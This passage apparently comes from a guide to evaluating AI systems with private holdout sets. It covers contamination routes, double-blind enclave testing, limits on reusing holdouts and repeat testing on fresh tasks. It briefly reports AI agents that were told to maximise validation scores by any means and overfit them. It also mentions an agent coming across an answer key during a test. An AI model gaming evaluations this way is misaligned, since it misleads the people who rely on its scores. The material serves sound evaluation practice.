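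If the families differ widely, the evaluator can first sort them into groups, such as coding and writing, and draw some from each. The number to withhold depends on the claim. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation of changes across families was 4 points, results from eight families predicted the next one to within 10 points either way. With four families, the same calculation gives 14 points. An evaluator who has only eight families may therefore need to write more families before a holdout can support any claim about new ones.

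#### Checking for overlap and sealing the list

Whoever checks for overlap has to see both the withheld and the development tasks, so they should be outside the team that designs the analysis. They can search for shared passages, links, files and answers, but such searches miss paraphrases, which can matter. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites earlier work in which a fairly small model reached the level of GPT-4 after training on reworded test questions. The checker should therefore also read a sample of tasks from each family. If a withheld family overlaps with a development family, the whole withheld family should move to the development side before any system runs on it.

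Test tasks can also leak through worked examples in the prompt. Pagadala removed every sealed question from the pool that supplied these examples.

The evaluator seals the assignment by listing every withheld task in a manifest file and putting the file's hash in the registered plan. Pagadala also wrote a script that would open the test set only once. It checked the hashes of the plan, settings, code and manifest, created a marker file, and only then read the results. When Pagadala later started the script again by mistake, the marker file prevented it from running. Like Zhang's locked physics plans, the script protects better against accidents than against a dishonest evaluator.

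All 8,517 questions also came from public benchmarks. Sealing them kept them from influencing Pagadala's design decisions, but Ouro could still have been trained on them. Preventing that requires keeping the tasks secret from the developer as well as the analyst.

### What a private set keeps out

Public questions do leak. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data for about half of the 31 models it tested. Leaks can distort a stability claim in either direction. A model that has memorised an answer may give it however the evaluator words the question, so it can look more robust to rewording than it is. If the evaluator changes the numbers in the question, the memorised answer becomes wrong and the model looks fragile.

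Leaked questions are only one of five routes that Angulo and colleagues distinguish. They sort contamination by what would prevent it.

| Route | What reaches the model | Example | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question, in any form, during training | A web crawl picks up a public benchmark | Withholding the questions, or removing them from the training data |
| Derivative | The material behind the question | A private genetics test uses published case reports | Controlling the sources, or writing questions that combine several |
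| Temporal | The outcome that the question asks the model to predict | A model "predicts" a gene that scientists found before its training ended | Asking about matters still unresolved when training ended |
| Distributional | The pattern that the questions follow | New word problems use a familiar template | Changing names and numbers, or generating new versions |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An agent comes across the answer key | Isolating the system and reading its transcripts |

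Their central argument is that a private test set closes only the first route. To tell the first route from the second, they ask whether withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure. It would have if the training set contains a translated or reworded test question, but not if it contains the case report from which somebody later wrote the question, since the report was public before the question existed. In the temporal case too, an evaluator can write a new question, keep it private, and still be asking for something the model has read. The acquired route covers any answer the system picks up while taking the test, so the evaluator has to check for it in every run.

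This is a logical argument, not an estimate of how much each route inflates real scores. Angulo and colleagues treat prior access as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score without using the claimed ability, so whether a route counts also depends on the claim. If a model answers a medical question by recalling a published case, that is contamination when the claim is about reasoning from evidence, but not when it is about medical knowledge.

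For claims about new task families, the distributional route, in which the model has trained on similar tasks, is the most troublesome, and withholding whole families only partly reduces the problem. The developer cannot have trained on a family's template if it appears nowhere in public, but if the secret family consists of school arithmetic problems, the model has seen thousands like them. Angulo and colleagues recommend deciding before the test how to alter the tasks without changing what they measure, for example with new names, new numbers or an irrelevant extra clause, and then reporting scores on the original and altered versions. The comparison is itself a stability claim, so it needs an equivalence test with a stated margin.

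### When the developer has practised for the test

A model can also do well on a private test because its developer prepared it for that type of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt named this *training on the test task* in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). For example, a developer might add many multiple-choice exams to the training data without including any benchmark questions. The researchers do not regard this as cheating, but it makes comparisons misleading, since one model may beat another only because it had more practice.

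Secrecy cannot remove that advantage. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) proposes giving every model the same practice. In *train-before-test*, the evaluator fine-tunes each model (trains it a little further) on the same set of examples of the task before scoring it. This raised the average rank agreement between benchmarks from 0.51 to 0.74, measured by Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On average, two benchmarks therefore went from agreeing on about 76% of pairs to about 87%.

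Unequal preparation thus seems to explain a good part of the disagreement between benchmarks. This matters for claims that a ranking is stable across task families, because the ranking may change only because developers practised for some families and not others. However, higher agreement after fine-tuning does not show that the new ranking is right for every purpose. A company that buys a model as it stands wants to know how it behaves without further fine-tuning.

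Train-before-test also makes it harder to keep a holdout private. Someone has to fine-tune each model on tasks like the withheld ones, so the evaluator must either show the developer some of these tasks or get enough access to do the fine-tuning. Closed models are usually fine-tuned on the developer's servers, where the examples are no longer secret.

### Hiding the construct, the distribution or the draw

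An evaluator who wants secrecy has to decide what to hide. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on evaluation, distinguishes three things. The *construct* is the ability the test is meant to measure, such as skill at everyday coding. The *distribution* is the procedure that produces tasks, including how often it produces each kind. The *drawn set* consists of the tasks actually on the test.

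Hiding the construct would leave readers unable to tell what a score means. The case for hiding the drawn set comes from game theory. The chapter describes evaluation as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The evaluator first announces how the test works, the developer then decides what to improve, and the evaluator scores the result. A developer who knows which tasks are in the set has no incentive to improve on anything else.

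Suppose, for example, that ten task families matter equally, the evaluator will test two, and a developer has 30 months of work to spend. In any family, the first 5-point gain takes one month, the second two, the third three, and so on.

- If the developer knows which two families the evaluator will test, it spends 15 months on each. Both gain 25 points, but the average over all ten families rises by only 5.
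- If any two families are equally likely, the developer's expected score is the average over all ten. Its best plan is to spend three months on each, which raises every family by 10 points.

The second developer gets a lower test score but produces a better system. The evaluator can get this effect by drawing new families for each test. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a fixed set also works as long as it stays hidden, but any leak brings back the first case.

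Even if the evaluator hides which task families were drawn, the developer may guess the distribution they were drawn from. Suppose the developer guesses that the evaluator will choose only from the five families that are easiest to score. It will spend six months on each of those and none on the others, and the average gain will fall from 10 points to 7.5. Let μ be the evaluator's weights on tasks by importance, and let π be the weights the developer expects on the test. The total variation distance between them, TV(μ, π), is the share of weight that would have to move to turn one into the other. If scores run from 0 to 1, using π instead of μ changes a system's average score by at most TV(μ, π). The system the developer chooses to build can therefore fall short of the best available one by at most twice that amount. The bound is very loose in this example, allowing a shortfall of 100 points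 when the actual shortfall is 2.5. Still, it shrinks as π approaches μ, so secrecy works best when the developer expects the test to weight tasks by their importance.

A builder can specialise in the test distribution without seeing any of the questions. Every published score and retired task reveals a little more about the hidden set, and repeated queries make the set lose its value faster. An evaluator can slow this by having many more task families than any one test uses.

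### Who holds the tasks

Keeping a test secret is harder with AI models than with people. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues compare AI benchmarks with the SAT, the American college admissions test. Test takers remember few questions and rarely spread them widely. But when an evaluator tests a model through its developer's servers, the developer receives every question and may log it. Evaluators have long relied on developers' promises to keep no logs.

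The evaluator can avoid this exposure by running the model on computers it controls. For years, NIST has tested face recognition software by running vendors' algorithms on images the vendors cannot see, and it often keeps the images secret after the evaluation ends. Anyone can do the same with an open model by downloading it. But the developers of leading closed models guard the weights, the internal numbers that make up a model, because of what they cost and what someone could do with them. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights just to protect a benchmark.

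If the evaluator's own organisation holds the tasks, the person who keeps them should not also design the analysis. A third party is a better custodian because it has no stake in the score or the claim. The custodian logs every use of the tasks and releases them only once the plan is on file.

#### What to release

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design, meaning the ability it should measure and the evidence that it does so. They count the scoring thresholds as content, so their proposal would keep these secret too, which conflicts with preregistration. For a stability claim, the tasks and answer keys should be secret, but the margin, the decision rule and a description of the scoring should be public.

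Evaluators can also release some of the tasks. The safest choice is to publish a few complete development families as examples, state the number and size of the withheld families, and explain how they drew the boundaries of those families. Releasing one example from each withheld family would reveal its template. After the test, evaluators can retire a family and publish all of it, which lets outsiders check at least that part of the result.

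#### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

Most discussion of outside testing has been about protecting the developer's secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators also need privacy, because without it people may find it hard to trust the evaluators' independence or results. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a trial meant to protect both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe it as a test in which the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

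The method depends on a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. The owner of the machine can switch it off but cannot read what is inside. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the scoring code.
2. One of them rents a machine from a cloud company and starts the enclave.
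3. The enclave produces a signed hash of all the software it is running, and each side checks it against the software it expects.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the benchmark to write code against.
5. Each side uploads its files through an encrypted connection. No code runs until both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends summary scores to the evaluator and shuts down.

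Each side may want to hide part of its code from the other, which complicates step 5. Each can black out those parts, while the enclave makes sure that the hidden code uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

The pilot had two parts, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first part with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second with its own prompts, to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes PySyft, had taken part in a smaller trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That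 trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side had anything confidential to protect.

The first part of the 2026 pilot is a good example of how to divide custody, because MLCommons owned the prompts, Google owned the model and AVERI ran the test. It also shows that a large company was willing to upload a commercial model's weights for such a test.

The guarantee still depends on trust. Trask and colleagues say that breaking it would require the cloud company and the chip manufacturer to work together. In the pilot, Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, so it held two roles that an evaluator would want to keep separate. An enclave on another company's cloud would have been stronger evidence of independence. The lowest layers of the chips' software are closed, so users have to trust the manufacturers, and a flaw in any layer of the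 software could undo the protection. All five organisations involved co-wrote the technical report, and half of its 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, so it is not an independent assessment.

The enclave protects against only the first of the five routes of contamination. It hides the prompts from the developer but not from the evaluator's own analysts, who could still tune their analysis to those prompts. The signed hash identifies the software in the enclave, but it cannot by itself show that the uploaded weights are the ones customers use. An evaluator who wants to test a stability claim this way should ask for more than overall scores, because the paired equivalence test needs the number of tasks in each family that changed in each direction. The enclave can compute those counts without revealing any tasks.

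### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot correct mistakes in tasks they cannot see, and many mistakes can build up as a result. Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, private. In June 2026 it published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected version of the hardest part, as part of a wider update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Until then, readers who used the scores had to assume that the problems were sound.

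Publishing the tasks does not guarantee that they are sound, and it means models can be trained on them. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a public set of 500 software tasks. The auditors found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. They also found that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks they examined had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. The rate among the other 362 tasks may be much lower, since the auditors chose tasks that models often failed, where faults were most likely. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Because the set was public, outsiders could check the auditors' findings against the tasks.

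Faulty tasks also bias stability claims by making a system look more stable than it is. A task that rejects every correct solution counts as a failure before and after the change, so it cannot show a difference. If 16% of tasks are like this and accuracy on the sound ones falls by 6 points, the measured fall is only about 5 points. Evaluators with private tasks should therefore let an independent reviewer check a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. If the reviewer finds no faults in 60 tasks, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the full set are faulty.

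A second drawback is that readers have to trust the evaluator's motives. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that runs a private benchmark and also sells services to developers might shape the test to suit its clients. Many private leaderboards with different results would also make models harder to compare. Independent custody helps with the conflict of interest, and a published design helps with both problems.

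Private benchmarks do not seem to stay useful for longer than public ones. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so alike that it can no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study by Akhtar and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), found that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones. This is a real objection to keeping a benchmark private to extend its life. It is a weaker objection to keeping one private to prevent leaks, because models can also saturate a test by getting better at what it measures. The comparison is also observational, and people may keep a benchmark private because they expect developers to compete hard on it, which could make it saturate sooner.

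Saturation especially threatens stability claims. When a model completes 99% of a family's tasks under both prompts, its results pass almost any equivalence test, whether or not the task files were secret. Withheld families therefore need to be hard enough for a drop in performance to show. The evaluator can judge this in advance only from similar development families.

Some evaluators mix public and private tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a combined index, has moved that index to 60% private questions. Outsiders can still inspect and rerun the public part, and they can compare a model's rank on the two parts. A model that ranks much higher on the public questions deserves a closer look, although the gap would not prove contamination, because the two parts may test different skills. An evaluator can make the comparison more informative by writing all the tasks to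 the same specification and choosing at random which to publish. For a claim about new task families, the evaluator should randomly choose whole families rather than individual tasks.

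## Limiting how often the holdout is used

A private holdout can lose its value even if its tasks stay secret. Suppose a custodian holds 100 tasks and reports only overall scores. An evaluator tests a prompt and gets 71%, changes a sentence and gets 74%, then keeps the change and continues this way for months. Each change the evaluator keeps did well on these 100 tasks partly by luck, so the score rises faster than the system's accuracy on other tasks of the same kind.

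*Adaptive reuse* means querying the same holdout repeatedly while letting earlier scores influence what to test next. Picking the best of twenty prepared configurations also inflates a score, but adaptive reuse can inflate it much more because the evaluator can build new candidates from what the earlier scores revealed.

### How large the error can get

One formula covers a single query, several fixed queries and several adaptive ones. Let n be the number of tasks in the holdout, drawn independently from all tasks of the relevant kind. Let ε be the largest gap to expect between a system's score on the holdout and its accuracy on all such tasks, and let δ be the accepted chance that some gap is larger. N is the number of different systems that the evaluator could possibly end up testing, counting each new prompt or setting as a new system. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages,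 then gives

ε = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For a single query, N = 1. With 100 tasks and δ at 5%, ε is 13.6 points. (The usual 95% interval for an accuracy near 70% extends only 9 points either side. Hoeffding's bound is wider because it holds for any accuracy.)

If the evaluator fixes k systems in advance, N = k and the error grows very slowly, as √(log k/n). Even 10,000 fixed queries on 100 tasks raise the bound only to 25.4 points.

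With adaptive queries, N has to include every system the evaluator might have tested after any possible sequence of answers. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses this way of counting to study AI agents that do machine learning research. An exact score on n tasks can take n + 1 values, so the last of k systems could be any of (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹. Apart from a factor that depends on log n, the bound now scales as √(k/n).

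| What the evaluator learns | Bound on 100 tasks | Bound on 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 13.6 points | 4.3 points |
| Five scores, all systems fixed in advance | 16.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Five adaptive queries, each answered "pass" or "fail" | 18.9 points | 6.0 points |
| Five adaptive queries, each answered with the exact score | 33.3 points | 12.5 points |
| Five adaptive queries, each answered with task-by-task results | No guarantee | No guarantee |

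The amount of feedback matters more here than the number of queries. Task families also raise the bounds. If 100 tasks form ten families whose members always pass or fail together, n is effectively 10, and the bound for a single query is 43 points.

### Scoring 69% by guessing

These bounds are upper limits, so real errors could be much smaller. But *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which the error does grow as √(k/n). A slightly stronger version of the attack, applied to a holdout of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, works as follows.

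1. Submit 400 sets of random answers and note each score.
2. Keep every set that scored at least 50%, and reverse all the answers in the others.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the 400 sets now give.

A random set's score has a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. On average it lands 0.80 standard deviations, or 1.26 points, from 50%, so after step 2 each set is right on about 51.26% of the questions. For any one question, the number of correct votes among the 400 has a mean of 205 and a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right if that number exceeds 200, which happens about 69% of the time.

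The final submission scores 69% on the holdout and 50% on new questions, because the attacker has learned only the answers to these 1,000. Blum and Hardt's version discards the sets that scored below half instead of reversing them, which leaves about 200 votes and gives a holdout score of 64%. In their simulation, which used 4,000 hidden answers for the leaderboard, the final submission did no better than chance on another 8,000 answers.

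If the attacker had fixed all 401 submissions in advance, the bound on the error would have been 7 points. The actual error is 19 points, and it comes from a single adaptive choice, the last submission. The only feedback the attack uses is whether each score was above or below 50%.

Few evaluators would deliberately combine choices that suited the holdout by chance, but someone who keeps each small change that raises the score does the same thing less efficiently.

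### Algorithms that release less

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, uses one part of the hidden test set for a public leaderboard and another for the final ranking. When Blum and Hardt wrote, Kaggle also limited how often people could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places. Blum and Hardt show that the attack still works when scores are rounded as coarsely as 1/√n, which is 1.6 points when n is 4,000 answers. Delaying the scores slows attackers and honest participants equally, but doesn't reduce the information the scores carry.

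#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to release a new score only when it is clearly better than the last.

1. Choose a step size, such as 1 point.
2. Score each submission on the holdout.
3. If it beats the best released score by more than the step, release the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, repeat the old best score.

This stops the attack because only about six or seven of 400 random submissions will beat every earlier one, which leaves the attacker very few useful sets to combine. The error of the leaderboard's best score grows at most as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log k/n).

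Participants get no score for a submission that fails to improve, so they cannot tell whether it fell slightly or far short. To guarantee an error within 10 points over 100 submissions, Blum and Hardt's theorem also requires a holdout of tens of thousands of items. They offer a version that sets the step from the data and needs no tuning, but they call its significance test a heuristic.

A participant with several accounts can get around the Ladder. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Large AI developers can do something similar on Chatbot Arena, the voting site where Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues found 16 more on the site's separate vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. The table's bounds do not apply to Chatbot Arena, which has no fixed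 holdout because visitors keep writing new prompts, but each variant still gives the developer another score to learn from. A custodian should therefore count queries by organisation, whatever name or account they come under.

#### Thresholdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes Thresholdout, a method that returns the result from the development data whenever it is close enough to the result from the holdout.

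1. Set a threshold, such as 1 point, and a budget of discrepancies.
2. For each query, compute the system's score on the development tasks and on the holdout.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, return the development score.
4. If they differ by more, return the holdout score with noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

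When the development and holdout scores agree, the evaluator learns only that the development score was about right. Thresholdout can therefore answer a very large number of queries, as long as the two scores disagree on few of them.

However, the formal guarantee requires about 1.4 million holdout items to answer 100 queries to within 10 points with 95% confidence and a budget of one discrepancy. That figure covers the worst case, and a much smaller set may work in practice, but without the guarantee. Thresholdout is also poorly suited to withheld task families, since the development and holdout scores may differ just because the families do, and every such difference uses up the budget.

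#### Accept or reject

Evaluators can also hide the scores and return only a decision. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a method of this kind for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, the system proposes K changes, and REUSE accepts at most one. If it has accepted p changes in the first t − 1 rounds, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p rounds with an acceptance. REUSE divides a total error rate of 5% among the tests in all possible histories, so it requires stronger evidence as the search goes on.

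Sun and colleagues had a language model propose up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts forest cover type. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused the same 2,000 test examples. Over 30 runs, always accepting the highest-scoring change led to about 390 acceptances, 75 of which brought no improvement on separate data. REUSE accepted about 96 changes, all of them real improvements. The final programs were about equally good, with gains of 7.04 and 7.02 points.

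A simpler method, which divided the 5% evenly among all 1,600 possible comparisons, also made no false acceptances, but its programs gained only 2.35 points. REUSE allows more error in the early rounds, when large improvements are easiest to find, which probably explains much of its advantage. The experiment therefore supports strict acceptance tests, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of correcting for adaptive reuse.

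Hiding the scores may harm results less than one would expect. Bertran and colleagues told their research agents only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, the agents ended with models at least as good as when they saw exact scores.

### Why large benchmarks have held up

Reuse seems to do less harm in practice than the bounds allow, even on the most popular benchmarks. Bertran and colleagues summarise two 2019 studies that looked for such harm. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another collection of labelled images. Accuracy fell noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over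 to the new ones, which suggests that reuse was not the main cause of the drop.

Blum and Hardt saw the same in a Kaggle competition on photo quality, where 200 teams made 1,785 usable submissions. The public and private scores differed by no more than chance could explain. In the forest experiment, even the method that made 75 false acceptances overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points.

Researchers have offered several explanations.

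- Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, as Mania and colleagues found for image classifiers, so thousands of submissions contain far fewer than thousands of distinct attempts.
- Tasks with many possible answers are harder to exploit than yes-or-no questions.
- People are influenced mostly by recent results and by their starting point, so they use much less of the available information than an attacker would.
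- Researchers who care only whether a new model clearly beats the last one are in effect running the Ladder by hand.
- Successful methods are simple to describe, so they cannot contain much information about particular test items.

Bertran and colleagues tested the last explanation. After an agent found a good model, they compressed its strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (roughly two dozen words) and gave that to a new agent with no access to the validation data. The new agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. They then gave other agents direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 points in those runs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. In all 38, a new agent with a prompt of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce the validation result.

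Another paper, *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026), infers too much from rising scores. In its evolutionary search over AI agents, scores on held-out tasks rose at every step, from 69% to 86% in one case. The paper takes this as a sign that no overfitting occurred, on the grounds that overfitting would make those scores peak and then fall. But held-out scores can keep rising while the scores used in the search rise faster, and reporting the search scores then exaggerates the gain.

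The reassuring studies are of limited use for stability claims because their test sets were large. The photo competition used 3,600 photos for its public scores, and Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples for nearly every dataset. A private holdout may contain only a hundred agent tasks. An equivalence test also gives a yes-or-no result, and a shift of one or two points can change it.

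### What happens with about 100 tasks

ARC Prize runs competitions on visual puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the private set for the original benchmark had only 100 puzzles, unchanged since 2019. Over four competitions, the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on it to participants. They saw a "significant risk of overfitting", because each score could reveal a little about the hidden puzzles.

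They did not measure how much overfitting had occurred. If all 10,000 entries had been fixed in advance, the bound would be the 25 points calculated above, and it would be higher for adaptive entries. The real error was probably well below either bound, since many teams worked separately and each had far fewer than 10,000 scores to learn from.

The organisers' remedy was to use two sets. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the next version of the benchmark, which has 120 semi-private puzzles for scores during a competition and another 120 private ones for the final result. The 2024 report says that this approach eliminates the risk of overfitting to the private set, but that is true only as long as final scores do not influence later entries. If several competitions use the same 120 private puzzles, teams can learn from one year's final scores before the next.

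*Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (Kooklan, 2026) analyses Kooklan's own entry in a medical imaging competition. The entry estimated muscle dimensions from 309 ultrasound images. Participants could see their scores on 103 of the images during the competition, and the other 206 decided the final ranking. The score was a weighted error, so lower was better.

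Kooklan compared the effects of 65 single changes on the public and private sets. Of the 29 changes that moved the public score by at least 0.01, 23 moved the private score in the same direction. Only 12 of the 21 changes that moved the public score by less than 0.003 did so, about as many as expected by chance. He had also tried 20 late corrections, of which 9 moved both scores in the same direction. Together, the corrections in his main entry improved the public score by 0.0092 but worsened the private score by 0.0003.

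He had tried to guard against this with an alternative entry that replaced the corrections for each type of scanner with a single overall adjustment. He reasoned that a simpler rule should generalise better. But he tuned the adjustment on the same 103 images, and the entry did worse on the private set than the one with separate corrections.

This is one person's entry in one competition, and the 206 private images are also a noisy sample. Kooklan calls the result adaptive overfitting, but choosing the best of about 20 corrections would produce much the same pattern even if none of them depended on earlier scores. Either way, public scores on about 100 items were a fair guide to large improvements but a poor guide to small changes, which are what stability claims are about.

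The problem is worse when the test set has only a handful of items. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), AI models built software agents and then improved them against tests that the models had written themselves, with a median of 7.5 examples. The agents built by Claude Opus 4.8 improved by an average of 16.9 points on the model's own tests, but by 3.2 points on held-out tasks. Reuse may not explain the whole gap, because the model's tests could also have been easy or unrepresentative.

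### How many queries to allow

It is best to query a confirmatory holdout only once per claim. The evaluator develops the system on other tasks, files the plan, and runs the registered test once. The ordinary error rates then apply without correction. A holdout of a few hundred tasks is also too small for the guarantees of the Ladder or Thresholdout, so an evaluator with so few tasks can rely only on limiting the number of queries.

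Each release of information from the holdout counts as a query if the information could influence a later choice. This includes a rank, a chart, a transcript of a failed task or a colleague's remark that the result "looked close". A run that crashes before anyone sees a result does not count, but the custodian should still log it. Several analyses of one set of results can count as a single query if the plan listed them all, but the plan must then account for multiple tests.

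#### Paying for a second attempt

Allowing only one attempt on the holdout can be too strict when tasks are expensive, since a single failure uses up the whole set. An evaluator can plan for a few attempts as follows.

1. Register the maximum number of attempts, k, and run each equivalence test at a level of 5%/k.
2. Submit the system to the custodian, who runs the registered test and answers only "pass" or "fail".
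3. After a pass, stop and make the claim.
4. After a fail, revise the system using development tasks only, and submit it again if any attempts remain.
5. After the last attempt, release the detailed results and retire the holdout from confirmatory use.

Dividing by k is enough here, even though the attempts are adaptive. The evaluator reaches the third attempt only after two fails, so only one history of results can precede it. Because that history reveals nothing else about the tasks, the third system can be treated as fixed in advance. REUSE's formula gives the same count, because with p = 0 there is one possible history.

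The extra attempts require more tasks. The model plan for the coding assistant needs 840 tasks in each of six families for an 80% chance of passing when the claim is true. With two attempts it needs about 990 per family, and with three about 1,070. An evaluator who expects to pass the first time can divide the error rate unevenly. Testing at 4% first and keeping 1% for a second attempt requires about 890 tasks per family, but the second attempt would have only a 44% chance of passing.

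More detailed feedback requires many more tasks. Suppose the custodian also names the families that failed. Six families can fail in 63 different combinations, so 63 different revised systems could reach the second attempt, and the evaluator has to divide that attempt's 2.5% by 63. The second attempt then needs about 1,780 tasks per family instead of about 990. Evaluators will want to know which family failed, so the plan should specify that the custodian won't tell them.

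Extra attempts are less suitable for claims about new task families, because the sample size for those claims is the number of families. With only eight families, the stricter error rate needed to allow extra attempts widens the prediction interval considerably.

#### When many developers use one benchmark

The organiser of a public benchmark cannot limit all participants to a single query between them. A reasonable compromise is to keep two holdout sets, one for frequent scoring and one for a single final test of each organisation's chosen system. The organiser should publish the number of queries on each set so that readers can judge how much the scores may have influenced the systems. The organiser should also keep final scores private until every organisation in the round has submitted, because organisations can learn from a rival's result.

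Organisers have to retire a holdout set according to a rule fixed in advance, such as at the end of a round or after the last permitted query. An organiser who decides case by case will be tempted to keep sets that give convenient results and retire the others. A retired set can still be used for development and for diagnosing failures, but the next confirmatory claim has to be tested on new tasks.

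## Repeating the test on fresh tasks

A claim that has passed one registered test on a private holdout may still be wrong. An equivalence test passes a false claim up to 5% of the time, and the batch of tasks may be unusual in a way nobody noticed. Repeating the test on fresh tasks can catch such errors, but only those that come from parts of the test the evaluator renews. Rerunning a task generator with new random numbers therefore reveals much less than commissioning new kinds of task.

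### What to renew

| What the evaluator renews | What stays fixed | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, the random choices inside a task generator | Templates, source material, system | The result does not depend on one draw from the generator | The first draw was lucky, or its exact tasks leaked |
| Items in the same families | Families, procedure for writing tasks, system | The result extends to other tasks of these kinds | Contamination, earlier selection or harder tasks |
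| Whole families | System, scoring rule, procedure for finding families | The result extends to at least some other kinds of task | Families differ more than the claim allows, though it may still hold for the original ones |
| Models | Tasks, prompts, analysis | The finding is not peculiar to one model | The finding depends on the model, though it may still hold for the first one |

It is best to change one thing at a time. If the evaluator introduces new tasks and a new model together and the result changes, nobody can tell which caused it. A pass in one row also does not count as a pass in another. For example, a study registered for the next released model still uses the same tasks.

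When a program writes the tasks, the easiest way to repeat the test is to run the program with new seeds. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* with ArxivRoll, a benchmark that a program builds from recent scientific preprints. Its tasks are to put a passage's shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps, or pick the text that comes next. They generated the computer science part 32 times from the same articles and tested Llama 3 8B on every version. The model's accuracy varied by about 2.5 points, with a standard deviation below 1. The seeds therefore matter little, though a 1-point gap between two models tested on different versions could be due to the seeds alone. Because all 32 versions used the same articles, the check does not show how much the score would change with newer ones.

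An evaluator can also use fresh seeds to detect a leak, by publishing the tasks from some seeds and withholding the rest. Both sets are equally hard on average, so a later model that does clearly better on the published set has probably trained on it. This comparison detects only memorised answers, because a model that has practised on the template will do equally well on both sets.

### Choosing the success rule in advance

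"The result replicated" can mean several things, and an evaluator who picks the meaning afterwards can usually find one that fits. Under the loosest rule, the difference only has to be in the same direction, so if system A beat system B the first time, A must beat B again. Two equally good systems would pass this test half the time. The test is more demanding when several families must all agree. With six independent families, two equally good systems would pass only once in 64 attempts on average. But direction is the wrong thing to check for most stability claims, because they claim that any change is small.

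A better rule for stability is to rerun the registered equivalence test on the fresh tasks with the same margin. For the coding assistant in the model plan, the evaluator would write 840 new tasks in each of the six families and run both prompts on them. The rerun does not use the old scores, so any luck or selection in them cannot affect the verdict.

A different claim is that the system's score on fresh tasks stays within 5 points of its old score. Testing this means comparing two separate samples, and both add sampling error. With accuracy near 75%, an 80% chance of supporting the claim requires about 1,280 tasks in each sample, compared with 514 in the earlier paired example. If the first evaluation used only 500 tasks, no fresh sample would be large enough to give that 80% chance, because the first score's standard error alone is 1.9 points and the test requires a combined standard error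 of 1.7 or less.

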